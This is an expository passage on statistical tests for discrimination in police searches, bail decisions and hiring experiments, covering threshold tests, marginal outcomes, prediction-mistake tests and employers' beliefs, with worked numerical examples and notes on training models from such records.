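If a model trained to predict searches saw only which side of town a driver came from, it would give both sides a 10% chance of a search in the single-standard town. In the double-standard town, it would give the south side 10% and the north side 5%, a gap due entirely to the officers' thresholds. If it also saw the evidence the officers saw, it would predict a search there for drivers with a 15% risk only when they came from the south side. A developer who screened training data with the outcome test, which compares hit rates, would reject the records from the single-standard town and accept those from the double-standard town.

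### Comparing officers with each other

Random assignment of cases can help researchers measure marginal outcomes, as it has for bail judges, but police do not stop drivers at random. Shamena Anwar and Hanming Fang (2006) compared officers of different races in the Florida Highway Patrol. They allowed for drivers who differ in risk and for officers of different races who have different thresholds for searching. If no officers are prejudiced, the group of officers that searches white drivers more often should also search Black drivers more often.

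Suppose white officers search 6% of white drivers and 10% of Black drivers, while Black officers search 4% and 8%. White officers search drivers of both races more often, which could just mean that they find searching less of a burden. But if Black officers searched 8% of each group, they would search white drivers more often than white officers do and Black drivers less often. If both groups of officers encounter the same mix of drivers, at least one group of officers must then be applying different standards to white and Black drivers.

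The comparison doesn't reveal which officers are prejudiced, and it misses any prejudice they all share. If every officer in the double-standard town used the same two thresholds, officers of different races would have identical search rates and the test would not detect the prejudice. Anwar and Fang found no evidence of prejudice in Florida. A later critique, *Replicability and Pitfalls in the Interpretation of Resampled Data*, reached the same conclusion about prejudice but could not reproduce two of Anwar and Fang's nine hit rates or several of the significance results they had used to support the model.

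### Estimating the thresholds

Another approach is to estimate the thresholds themselves. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) do this in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, after showing why search rates and hit rates are not enough. In their example, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which discriminate against red drivers, can produce those figures. If the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, the same figures can result from thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which discriminate against blue drivers.

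The threshold test assumes that each driver has some probability p of carrying contraband, that an officer searches when p reaches a threshold, and that the search then succeeds with probability p. Within each racial group in each police department, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, which here has one parameter for the average and another for how tightly drivers cluster around it. Together with the threshold, this gives three unknowns for each group in each department, but the records contain only a search rate and a hit rate. Four racial groups and 100 departments would have 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates.

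To reduce the number of unknowns, Simoiu and colleagues assume that race and department contribute separately to risk. A group's average risk, measured in log-odds, is a race effect plus a department effect, and a similar rule sets how tightly risks cluster around that average. The 400 distributions then need only 206 parameters, for a total of 606 with the thresholds. The test also pulls estimates for departments with few stops towards the average. It can separate thresholds from risk only because of the assumption that the difference between racial groups follows the same pattern in every department.

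They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest local police departments between 2009 and 2014.

| Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The hit rates for Black and white drivers are close, but the estimated threshold for Black drivers is less than half the threshold for white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test suggests discrimination against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%), yet the estimated threshold was lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%). Simoiu and colleagues suggest that Black drivers may more often have had contraband in plain view. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search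 prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeed unusually often.

The gap in thresholds persisted when the researchers split the data by year, time of day, age or gender, and when they counted only searches that required stronger evidence. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly found almost no difference. The model also reproduced the observed search rates almost perfectly, but this is weak support for its thresholds, because the red and blue drivers' rates fit two opposite sets of thresholds equally well. The researchers also could not rule out that officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched Black and Hispanic drivers. An officer who cares more about finding cocaine than marijuana would search for cocaine on weaker evidence, whatever the driver's race.

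Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2017), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, developed a much faster version of the threshold test, which researchers have used on tens of millions of stops across the United States. Gaebler and Goel (2025) later criticised the approach in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, writing that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them.

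One proposed test combines the two older ones and reports discrimination only when officers search a group more often and find contraband on it less often. This works if the group's share of drivers at each risk level steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. If the group has lower risk, officers who applied the same risk threshold to everyone would search it less often, so a higher search rate means they applied a lower threshold to it. If the group has higher risk, a single threshold would produce a higher hit rate, so a lower hit rate means a lower threshold. Whichever group is riskier, one of the two older tests is right, so when they agree, their answer must be correct.

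Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint applies the combined test to 2.8 million stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. The test indicates discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Because its assumptions are weaker, the test is often inconclusive, as in the double-standard town and for Black drivers in Raleigh. It can also be wrong when risks vary much more in one group than in the other, as they do for the blue drivers with a 25% threshold.

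### Officers who misjudge the risk

All these methods assume that officers judge risk correctly given what they can see. Shea makes this assumption explicit by deriving the search threshold from an officer's utilities, which gives it the same form as a doctor's treatment threshold. The method allows the threshold to vary from stop to stop and evaluates officers one at a time, and it found bias in 6 of 50 Nashville officers. But it sets each officer's belief equal to the true probability that the driver has contraband, given everything the officer has noticed.

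Suppose officers make Judge B's mistake. They search anyone they believe has at least a 10% risk, but they overestimate the risk of every south-side driver by five percentage points, so they search south-side drivers whose true risk is only 5%. A threshold test that worked perfectly would report thresholds of 5% for south-side drivers and 10% for everyone else, the same as for officers who share Judge A's double standard. A model trained to predict the searches would also learn the same thing from either group of officers. Gaebler and Goel accept that their test can't distinguish the mistake from the double standard, and they count both as discrimination because they define discrimination by comparing decisions with true risk.

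## Bail judges in New York: bias, error or private information

New York City's bail judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Judges who sit in the same courtroom at similar times therefore see similar mixes of defendants, which lets researchers compare them in a way that traffic stops do not. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, the difference comes from the judges.

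Because cases are assigned almost at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. A slightly more lenient judge releases a few people whom a stricter judge would detain, and their later behavior shows how much risk judges accept at the margin. Very lenient judges also release many people of the kind that strict judges detain, which gives some evidence about the outcomes missing from strict judges' records.

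### Defendants at the margin

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 100 white defendants and 100 Black defendants.

| Defendants | Strict judge: released, then rearrested | Lenient judge: released, then rearrested | Rearrests among the lenient judge's ten extra releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70, 10 | 80, 14 | 4 of 10 |
| Black | 60, 9 | 70, 11 | 2 of 10 |

Average rearrest rates hardly differ by race. Of the people the lenient judge releases, 17.5% of white defendants and 15.7% of Black defendants are rearrested. But the rearrest rate is 40% among the ten extra white defendants and 20% among the ten extra Black defendants. At the margin, these judges take bigger risks on white defendants.

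The subtraction works only if the strict judge would also detain everyone the lenient judge detains. If the two judges disagree about who is dangerous, the difference of ten releases mixes people only the lenient judge would release with people only the strict judge would release. The ten also fall at different points between the two judges' thresholds, so their average risk only approximates the marginal risk. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) shows that an estimate of this kind approaches the true bias as the gaps in leniency between judges shrink, if a second condition also holds.

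Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used data from Miami and Philadelphia, where judges set money bail 3.6 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white ones and, when they did, set it $9,923 higher on average. They found bias against Black defendants at the margin. According to Equitable Growth's *The unfortunate power of stereotypes*, they attribute this bias to stereotypes that distort judges' predictions rather than to open prejudice. The marginal outcomes alone can't support that explanation, because Judge A's double standard and Judge B's false belief would produce the same gap. The case for stereotypes rests on other evidence, such as the larger bias they found among inexperienced and part-time judges.

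Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that unbiased judges need not have equal marginal outcomes across races. Suppose judges think that jail does more harm to people who would lose a job over it. They release defendants with jobs at risks of up to 30% and defendants without jobs at risks of up to 20%, whatever their race. If 60% of the marginal white defendants and 40% of the marginal Black defendants have jobs, the marginal risks are 26% and 24%. The test would wrongly indicate bias against Black defendants. To exclude such cases, a researcher has to assume that unrecorded factors affect the decision only through the expected outcome, which is a strong restriction on how judges think.

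Peter Hull replied in 2021 that the test can still be used to answer a narrower question. A gap in marginal outcomes means that the judges are not applying one standard to accurate estimates of everyone's risk. It does not show whether the cause is a preference about race, a false belief, or a preference about something correlated with race, such as employment.

Many courts do not assign cases at random. For those courts, Grau and Vergara (2021), in *An Observational Implementation of the Outcome Test*, predict each defendant's chance of release from the recorded facts and look at the people who were released despite a low predicted chance. Private information can undermine this approach, because the judge may have released someone with an alarming file after learning something very reassuring in court, and then the decision wasn't close.

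### How much of the racial gap survives a like-for-like comparison

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) measure how differently New York's judges treat white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released, regardless of the judges' motives. They call this difference disparate impact, after the American legal doctrine under which a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them.

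The table shows the calculation for an invented court that releases 80% of white defendants and 70% of Black defendants. "Misconduct" means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

| Per 100 defendants | Would commit misconduct if released | Of those, released | Would not commit misconduct | Of those, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 16 (53%) | 70 | 64 (91%) |
| Black | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 50 (83%) |

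The racial gap in release is 3.3 percentage points among defendants who would commit misconduct, who make up 35% of the total, and 8.1 points among the 65% who would not. The weighted average of these gaps, 6.4 points, is the disparate impact. The other 3.6 points of the ten-point gap come from the racial difference in misconduct risk.

Court records supply everything in the table except the totals of 30 and 40, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. A judge who released everyone would reveal those totals, and because cases are randomly assigned, they would also hold for other judges' defendants. New York has no such judge, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate. If misconduct among released defendants is 20% for judges who release 70%, 23% for those who release 80% and 26% for those who release 90%, a straight line gives 29% for a judge who releases everyone. The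 result depends on the shape of that line, but the method doesn't require strict judges to detain everyone that lenient judges do.

By the study's most conservative estimate, disparate impact accounts for 4.2 points, or 62%, of New York's 6.8-point gap in release rates. Comparing only defendants with similar criminal histories and charges would have lowered that estimate to 3.5 points, because it leaves out the disparate impact that arises from judges' use of those characteristics. At least 87% of judges contributed to the disparate impact. It was larger among strict judges and among those who were not newly appointed. This seems to conflict with the finding from Miami and Philadelphia that inexperienced judges were more biased, although the two studies measure different things.

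Even Judge C, who detained Sutton over a threat in the corridor, could have a disparate impact. If such threats are more common among defendants from the south side, harmless people from the south side will also make them more often, and Judge C will detain more harmless people from that side of town. So a figure of 62% does not mean that prejudice causes 62% of the gap.

To investigate causes, Arnold and colleagues add a model in which judges differ in how much risk they accept and how well they detect it. Using it, they find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. In the model, a higher average risk among Black defendants widens the disparate impact, while judges' less precise information about them narrows it. These conclusions require more assumptions than the 62% estimate, which doesn't depend on a theory of how judges decide.

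### An algorithm that predicts defendants and one that predicts judges

If judges made the best use of what they knew, an algorithm with less information would be unlikely to outperform them. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using 758,027 New York cases. They trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk the city's judges were supposed to consider.

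Random assignment of cases let the researchers compare the algorithm with judges without guessing what detained defendants would have done if released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and let the algorithm choose ten more to detain. They can then compare the number of missed court dates among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's 80. In the actual cases, the algorithm's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judges' choices did.

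In a broader simulation, the algorithm could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without detaining more people, or cut detention by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. These estimates are less certain because they assume that detained defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar files. But some of the judges' choices looked poor even without that assumption. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

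The researchers also trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. Releasing defendants according to its predictions led to better outcomes than the judges' own decisions. This is the bootstrapping effect that Goldberg found among clinical psychologists, and it suggests that mood and irrelevant impressions harmed the judges' decisions more than private information improved them.

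Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reexamines the New York judges' decisions under weaker assumptions. Rambachan points out in the 2022 draft that comparing one algorithm with all the judges together shows mistakes only if the judges have the same values and equally good private information, and if their values don't vary with the defendant. Without those assumptions, a judge who departs from the algorithm may have a different goal or information the algorithm lacks.

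### Why almost any record can be justified

Suppose a judge has seen 100 defendants on their first arrest and 100 who have missed court dates before.

| Defendants | Released | Failed to appear after release | Detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrest | 70 | 3 (4%) | 30 |
| Earlier missed court dates | 50 | 20 (40%) | 50 |

Detaining 30 people from such a reliable group while releasing 50 from such an unreliable one looks like a mistake, but there are two ways to defend it.

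The judge's values might differ between the groups. A judge who accepted a 45% risk from people with missed court dates, but only a 10% risk from people on their first arrest, could produce this record with perfectly accurate beliefs. Those priorities would be odd, but the data do not rule them out.

Alternatively, the judge might have excellent private information. Perhaps all 30 detained first-time defendants had let slip that they were about to leave the country. A single threshold of 50% would then explain every decision in the table. The records can't disprove this, because the 30 are in jail and had no chance to flee.

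Rambachan proves that these defences are always available. If the judge's values may depend on every recorded characteristic, any pattern of choices is consistent with accurate beliefs, as long as the detained defendants could be at least as risky as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. If the missing outcomes may take any value, the same is true even when the judge's values are the same for everyone. Showing that a judge has made a mistake therefore requires both an assumption about values and some limit on the missing outcomes.

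### How misrankings expose mistakes

The assumption about values is an exclusion restriction, which specifies that certain characteristics affect what the judge believes but not what the judge wants. In the example, missed court dates could change the judge's estimate of the risk, but not how bad the judge considers a needless detention or a failure to appear. The same threshold t must then apply to both groups. A judge with accurate beliefs releases people whose risk is at most t and detains people whose risk is at least t, so for any two groups under the same threshold:

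failure rate among those released in one group ≤ t ≤ failure rate among those detained in the other

Of the released defendants who had missed court dates before, 40% failed to appear, so t must be at least 40%. Therefore, at least 40% of the detained first-time defendants would have to be people who would have failed to appear if released.

A lenient colleague's records can show whether that is possible. Suppose the colleague saw 100 similar first-time defendants and released 95, of whom 5 failed to appear. Even if the other 5 would all have failed to appear, the total would be only 10. Cases are assigned at random, so about the same limit applies to the first judge's 100 defendants. Three of them failed to appear after being released, so at most 7 of the 30 in jail, or 23%, would have done so. That is well below 40%, so no threshold fits.

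Rambachan calls this a misranking. The judge could have done better without knowing anything more. Detaining ten random released defendants with missed court dates and releasing ten random detained first-time defendants would prevent about four failures and cause at most 2.3, with the same number of people in jail. The swap is an improvement whatever weight the judge gives to failures and needless detentions, because it reduces both.

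When a judge has no misrankings, the same inequality gives a range for the judge's values. If only 8 of the 50 released defendants who had missed earlier court dates had failed to appear, any threshold between 16% and 23% would fit the record. Narrowing that range would require additional assumptions.

The exclusion restriction also determines which errors the test can detect. A researcher who suspects racial prejudice can let the threshold vary with race, so that Judge A's double standard does not count as a mistake. But Judge B then passes the test too, because the extra ten points don't change the ranking of defendants within each race. The test detects misuse of characteristics that are excluded from the judge's values, but if the threshold may vary by group, it misses any stereotype that shifts a whole group equally.

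A wrong exclusion restriction can make a sensible judge look mistaken. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give the example of family circumstances that come up in court but not in the file. If these circumstances made a defendant more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to detain, the judge would knowingly release some riskier people, and the test would count those releases as prediction errors.

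### What New York's judges got wrong

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, each with at least 5,000 cases. Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced 134,062 types, averaging about four cases each across all the city's judges. So Rambachan instead trained a model on defendants released by other judges and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Rambachan then compared released defendants in the riskier half with detained defendants in the safer half, using the most lenient fifth of judges to put bounds on the missing outcomes.

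| Characteristics that may affect the judge's threshold | Judges failing the test | Judges failing after correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction accounts for the false alarms that testing 25 judges at once will produce. In the published paper, the estimated share of New York judges who make systematic mistakes is at least 20%, or at least five of the 25 tested. This is a minimum because a judge who makes mistakes can still pass the test if some combination of values and private information could explain them.

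The share of judges who fail depends heavily on how a bad outcome is defined. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted any new arrest along with failures to appear, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they treated failure to appear, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes that a judge might weigh differently, the figure went back to 20%.

The judges who failed had mostly underreacted to differences in risk. Rambachan measures this with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a high-risk group has an 80% chance of missing court and a low-risk group has a 20% chance, but a judge puts them at 67% and 33%. The true odds are 4 and 1/4, which differ by a factor of 16. The judge's odds are about 2 and 1/2, which differ by a factor of 4. The judge's factor divided by the true factor is 1/4, and any value below 1 is an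 underreaction.

A judge who put the same two groups at 75% and 43% would also score 1/4. The method can show how far apart the judge's beliefs are, but not their level, because a judge who thinks everybody is riskier behaves like one with a lower threshold. When Rambachan compared the riskiest tenth of defendants with the safest tenth, every estimate precise enough to be informative was below 1 for the judges who failed the test.

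The worst misrankings all involved defendants in the two riskiest or two safest bands, and every judge passed in the middle of the risk range. When thresholds could vary by race and age, 75% of the worst misrankings involved Black defendants. The checks for random assignment worked for every group except young Black defendants, which is a weakness here. According to Rambachan and Ludwig, at least 31% of decisions had to be mistaken to account for the record of the typical judge among the 12 who failed before correction. They note that New York changed its bail law in 2019, so judges may behave differently now.

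### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Since the errors were concentrated among the riskiest and safest defendants, Rambachan compared using an algorithm for all of a judge's decisions with using it only for those defendants.

Whether either arrangement is an improvement depends on how a policymaker weighs the two kinds of error. If a failure to appear has weight 1 and a needless detention has weight c, the policymaker would detain defendants whose risk of failing to appear is above c / (1 + c). Because outcomes are missing for detained defendants, Rambachan compared the worst results consistent with the data under each arrangement.

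For the judges who made systematic mistakes, replacing only the extreme decisions was at least as good as the status quo at every value of c, and up to 20% better at some. Replacing all their decisions was better than the status quo at most values of c, but when c was between 0.3 and 0.8 (thresholds from 23% to 44%), it brought no improvement or made outcomes up to 25% worse. In that range, the algorithm's release rate was closest to the judges', so full replacement could gain little by correcting their values and still discarded whatever they had learned in court. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make outcomes worse.

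A developer training a bail model on these records would therefore have reason to use outcomes rather than the judges' decisions for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, since a model that copied the judges there would copy their underreaction. In the middle of the range, the judges may be responding to information missing from the file, so it would be better to leave those decisions to them.

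These comparisons assume that courts follow the algorithm every time. Rambachan and Ludwig call this a thought exercise, because in practice judges make the final decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override algorithmic advice, and that the advice has so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

### Do judges follow simple rules?

All of the work above treats the judge's reasoning as hidden. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to write that reasoning down in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* They studied 22,361 cases from Harris County, Texas, in which 21 magistrates decided whether to release people on a personal bond, which requires no payment up front. For each magistrate, they looked for short decision trees, each a sequence of at most five questions about things like age, earlier warrants and pending cases.

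They collected every tree that predicted a magistrate's decisions about equally well, instead of picking one best tree. They then set aside the cases that all of these trees got wrong, which were 2% to 33% of a magistrate's decisions. On the remaining cases, small trees matched the decisions 75% to 100% of the time. But a rule that always refused a personal bond would also do well, because the magistrates refused one in 82.5% of all cases.

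The researchers read the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of the cases they had set aside. In every one they found a data error, a charge from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database had no place for. The last two are private information like Judge C's, which the researchers could recover from the documents. But someone who reads a case file knowing that the decision was unusual may find an explanation too easily, and the study doesn't establish that the details made the magistrates' predictions more accurate.

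Magistrates also often disagreed with one another. Each gave similar defendants the same result 76% of the time, but two magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A model trained on all the magistrates together would blend their rules into one that none of them follows. Training a separate model for each would keep the rules distinct but would not explain them. A magistrate who is more lenient with young defendants may want to spare them jail or may expect them to return to court, and the Harris County study has no data on what defendants did after release.

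## Hiring experiments that measure what employers believe

A researcher who wants to know whether a magistrate expects young defendants to return to court could ask. Economists long avoided such questions because they trusted people's actions more than their statements. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued that economists should ask people about their expectations, because the same choices can come from many combinations of preferences and expectations.

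One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as evidence that people value fairness. Suppose the sum is $12 and a proposer wants to keep as much as possible. If the proposer thinks that even an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance, rising to 100% at $6, the best offer is $3. If the proposer thinks the chance starts at zero and reaches 100% at either $6 or $12, the best offer is $6. A proposer who cares equally about both players' payoffs would offer $6, $6 and $8 under the same three beliefs. Four of the six combinations of preference and belief lead to an offer of half, so that offer doesn't reveal whether the proposer is fair or selfish.

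Economists usually get around this by assuming that people's expectations are correct, which Manski finds implausible. A teenager deciding whether to go to college has to estimate how much a degree will raise their earnings, which labour economists still disagree about. He recommends asking people for probabilities, such as their chance of losing their job, as surveys have increasingly done since the early 1990s. People who are unsure of the probability could give a range.

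### One gap in pay, many explanations

In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, first circulated in 2019, Bohren and colleagues apply a similar argument to discrimination. Suppose an employer earns one cent for each question a worker answers correctly and sets pay by this rule:

wage offer = believed productivity − distaste

The employer offers 40 cents to workers from the north side of town and 34 cents to workers from the south side. Let b be how many fewer questions the employer expects south-side workers to answer correctly, and let d be the employer's extra distaste for hiring them, in cents. Any employer with b + d = 6 would make the same offers. Bohren and colleagues call the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same discrimination an isodiscrimination curve. Here it is a straight line, and the table shows four employers on it. South-side workers actually answer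 two fewer questions correctly than north-side workers.

| Employer | Expected shortfall (b) | Distaste (d) | Gap in offers | Distaste inferred by assuming accurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the groups perform equally | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Knows the true shortfall | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Has no distaste | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Prefers south-side workers | 8 | −2 | 6 | 4 |

A researcher who assumes that employers' beliefs are accurate, as the tests of police searches do, subtracts the true shortfall of two from the gap of six and infers a distaste of four for every employer. This figure is correct only for the employer who knows the true shortfall. The researcher attributes prejudice to the employer who has none and understates the prejudice of the employer who thinks the groups perform equally. More data on offers and performance would not distinguish the four employers.

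Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination that ten leading economics journals published between 1990 and 2018. All but three found discrimination, and 49 tested whether it came from tastes or beliefs. Only seven of the 105 tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

One way to separate tastes from beliefs is to give employers more evidence about each worker. Suppose an employer estimates a worker's ability by giving a test score a weight of 0.8 and the believed group average a weight of 0.2, as in Phelps's formula, and hires when the estimate reaches 6. If the employer believes that north-side workers average 5, they need a score of 6.25. One employer has the same belief about south-side workers but hires them only when the estimate reaches 6.4. Another hires anyone whose estimate reaches 6 but believes that south-side workers average only 3. Both employers require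 a score of 6.75 from south-side workers, half a point more than from north-side workers. As workers take more tests, employers rely less on group averages, so the second employer's gap shrinks toward zero while the first employer still requires higher scores from south-side workers.

| Tests per worker | Extra points required by the employer with a higher bar | Extra points required by the employer with a lower belief |
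|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

With unlimited tests, only the gap of 0.4 in the employer's bar remains. The extra evidence must be of the same kind, such as a second score on the same test. A school record wouldn't work, because the employer might think school records are more informative for one group than the other.

The method separates preferences from beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs are accurate. Even an employer with accurate beliefs would treat groups differently as the evidence improved. A theoretical paper, *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025), divides the effect of extra information on average pay into two parts: the effect of the information's ordinary usefulness to employers and the effect of correcting their mistakes.

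Deb and Renou (2021) propose a test that doesn't require accurate beliefs. It applies the reasoning used to compare white and Black officers in Florida to individual job applications. Suppose one employer reads two applications, invites the man to interview and rejects the woman, while another employer reads the same two applications and does the reverse. If they believe the same things about each applicant, at least one of them must have different thresholds for men and women. But if only one employer believes a stereotype, the test can misclassify that belief as a taste. Deb and Renou show that when employers have private information, any pattern of choices can be explained without a difference in tastes.

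### A maths test with 577 employers

Bohren and colleagues also ran an experiment in February 2018 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 589 "workers", 392 from the United States and 197 from India, to answer 50 multiple-choice maths questions. They then recruited 577 other people as "employers" and told them that the average score was 36.95. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles, which gave country, age, gender and details such as favourite film and preference for tea or coffee, but not scores.

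For each profile, employers stated the most they would pay to hire the worker, from 0 to 50 cents. The researchers then picked one of the profiles and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was at least that price, the employer paid the price and received one cent for each correct answer. Employers had no reason to overstate or understate what they thought the worker was worth, because their offer determined only whether they hired the worker, not the price they paid.

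Afterwards, the employers estimated the average scores of men, women, Americans, Indians, people aged 33 or under and people over 33. The table compares the gaps in their offers with the gaps in actual and believed scores. The last two columns show the preference inferred by subtracting either the actual or the believed gap in scores from the gap in offers.

| Comparison | Gap in offers (cents) | Gap in actual scores | Gap in believed scores | Preference inferred from actual scores | Preference inferred from stated beliefs |
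|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian minus American workers | 2.14 | −0.65 | 2.72 | 2.79 for Indians | 0.58 against Indians |
| Men minus women | 1.05 | 3.32 | 1.89 | 2.27 against men | 0.84 against men |
| 33 or under minus over 33 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1.84 | 0.17 for younger workers | 1.30 against younger workers |

Indian workers received higher offers than Americans although they scored no better. Employers mistakenly believed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which is more than enough to explain the gap in offers. A standard test would instead indicate prejudice against Americans. Men received higher offers than women, but the difference did not fully reflect men's higher scores. Much of this shortfall came from employers underestimating the gap in scores, though the standard test would indicate prejudice against men.

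The preferences inferred from stated beliefs should not be taken too literally either. In all three comparisons, the offers differ less than the beliefs do. It seems more likely that employers adjusted their offers for only part of the difference they expected than that they disliked Indians, men and the young. Bohren and colleagues suggest that some people equalise pay because they think it is fair, even when they expect one group to perform better. In the subtraction, that would appear as a distaste for the group they expect to perform better.

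Gagnon and Nosenzo (2026), in *Discrimination Preferences*, found that such motives are common. They asked 3,537 British adults to choose which workers should receive a bonus, and told them each group's average productivity and how much they would earn by choosing from it. When the groups were equally productive and equally profitable, 89% to 95% of participants treated them equally, depending on whether the groups differed by ethnicity, gender or LGBTQ+ status. When one group was more productive but no more profitable, 39% to 58% favoured it, apparently to reward merit, while 37% to 50% refused to discriminate. When favouring the more productive group also paid more, 32% still refused. Employers' beliefs about a group are therefore not enough to predict how they will treat it.

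### Beliefs that serve as excuses

Employers might invent beliefs to justify their offers, especially because Bohren and colleagues asked for beliefs after the hiring task. To check, the researchers paid half the employers for accuracy. These employers could earn $5 minus the error in one of their six answers, compared with $2 for taking part. Their answers were nearly identical to the other employers' answers, so most employers were probably not lying about their beliefs.

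Paying employers for accurate answers can't reveal that a belief is an excuse if they sincerely hold it. In *A note on motivated cognition and discriminatory beliefs*, Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) varied whether participants needed to justify taking money from refugees. According to *Motivated cognition drives discriminatory beliefs*, a summary by the German labour economics institute IZA, participants who could profit at refugees' expense gave higher estimates of how many refugees held regressive views on women's rights. The effect was concentrated among people with below-median incomes. A researcher who recorded only those estimates would attribute the treatment of refugees to a mistaken belief and miss that the opportunity to take their money had helped produce that belief.

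Answers may also depend on the investigator's race. Opoku-Agyeman and Rackstraw (2026), in *Belief Updating, Observability, and Race in the Labor Market*, randomly assigned participants to a study led by either a Black or a white investigator. Participants with a Black investigator rated Black workers as more productive. The investigator's race may have changed what participants believed, or only what they were willing to say.

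### What employers did with the facts

After the belief questions, Bohren and colleagues showed every employer the true average for each group: 37.14 for Americans and 36.58 for Indians, and 38.32 for men and 35.28 for women. The employers then made offers on ten more profiles. The facts should change the offers if wrong beliefs came from a lack of information, but should have little effect if the beliefs were a cover for dislike.

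The premium for Indian workers fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07, mostly because offers to Americans rose. The gap between men and women grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because employers had underestimated the difference in scores. Correcting beliefs can therefore increase discrimination. The increase in the gender gap was only marginally significant in the simplest comparison, but clearer in one that adjusted for differences between employers and for workers' country and age.

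Bohren and colleagues conclude that inaccurate beliefs caused most of the original discrimination, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Half the premium for Indian workers remained after employers saw a table showing that Indians had scored slightly lower. The researchers did not ask employers about their beliefs again, so nobody knows whether they doubted the figures or believed them and still preferred Indian workers. The experiment also had no comparison group that made the later offers without seeing the figures. Some employers may have changed their offers because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

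Emma Rackstraw designed an experiment to examine how employers respond to information about a group's average performance. In the plan, registered as *Inaccurate Beliefs & Bias-Motivated Updating* (2022), employers make offers on eight résumés and then see the average maths score of a small sample from each group. By chance, that sample may make a group look better or worse than it is. An employer who merely lacks information should respond as strongly to good news about Black workers as to bad news. *Bias-Motivated Updating in an Online Labor Market* (revised 2025) reports that employers with a stronger implicit bias against Black workers, as measured by a timed word-association test, gave more weight to news that agreed with that bias.

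An employer can also respond too weakly to facts without disliking anyone. *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) cites experiments in which employers gave new information too little weight, which increased discrimination against members of disadvantaged groups. But a strong response doesn't prove that the original belief was formed in good faith. *Statistical Discrimination Revisited*, a summary from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, describes experiments by Markus Eyting in which supplying information greatly reduced discrimination that came from motivated reasoning, as long as participants had little room to reinterpret the information. So a change in behaviour shows that the belief mattered, but not why the person held it.

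Outside a laboratory, accurate information may not exist. Bohren and colleagues cite research finding that baseball pitchers from minority groups expected umpires to be biased and changed how they pitched, which made their recorded performance worse. An employer given those records might mistake the effects of earlier discrimination for differences in ability.

### Adding beliefs to the training data

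A model trained on the employers' first 20 offers would learn to offer Indian workers about two cents more than American workers. If the data also included each employer's stated beliefs, a developer could train one model to predict the beliefs from the profile and another to predict the offer from the beliefs. The developer could then replace the predicted beliefs with estimates based on actual scores and decide separately which of the employers' preferences to keep.

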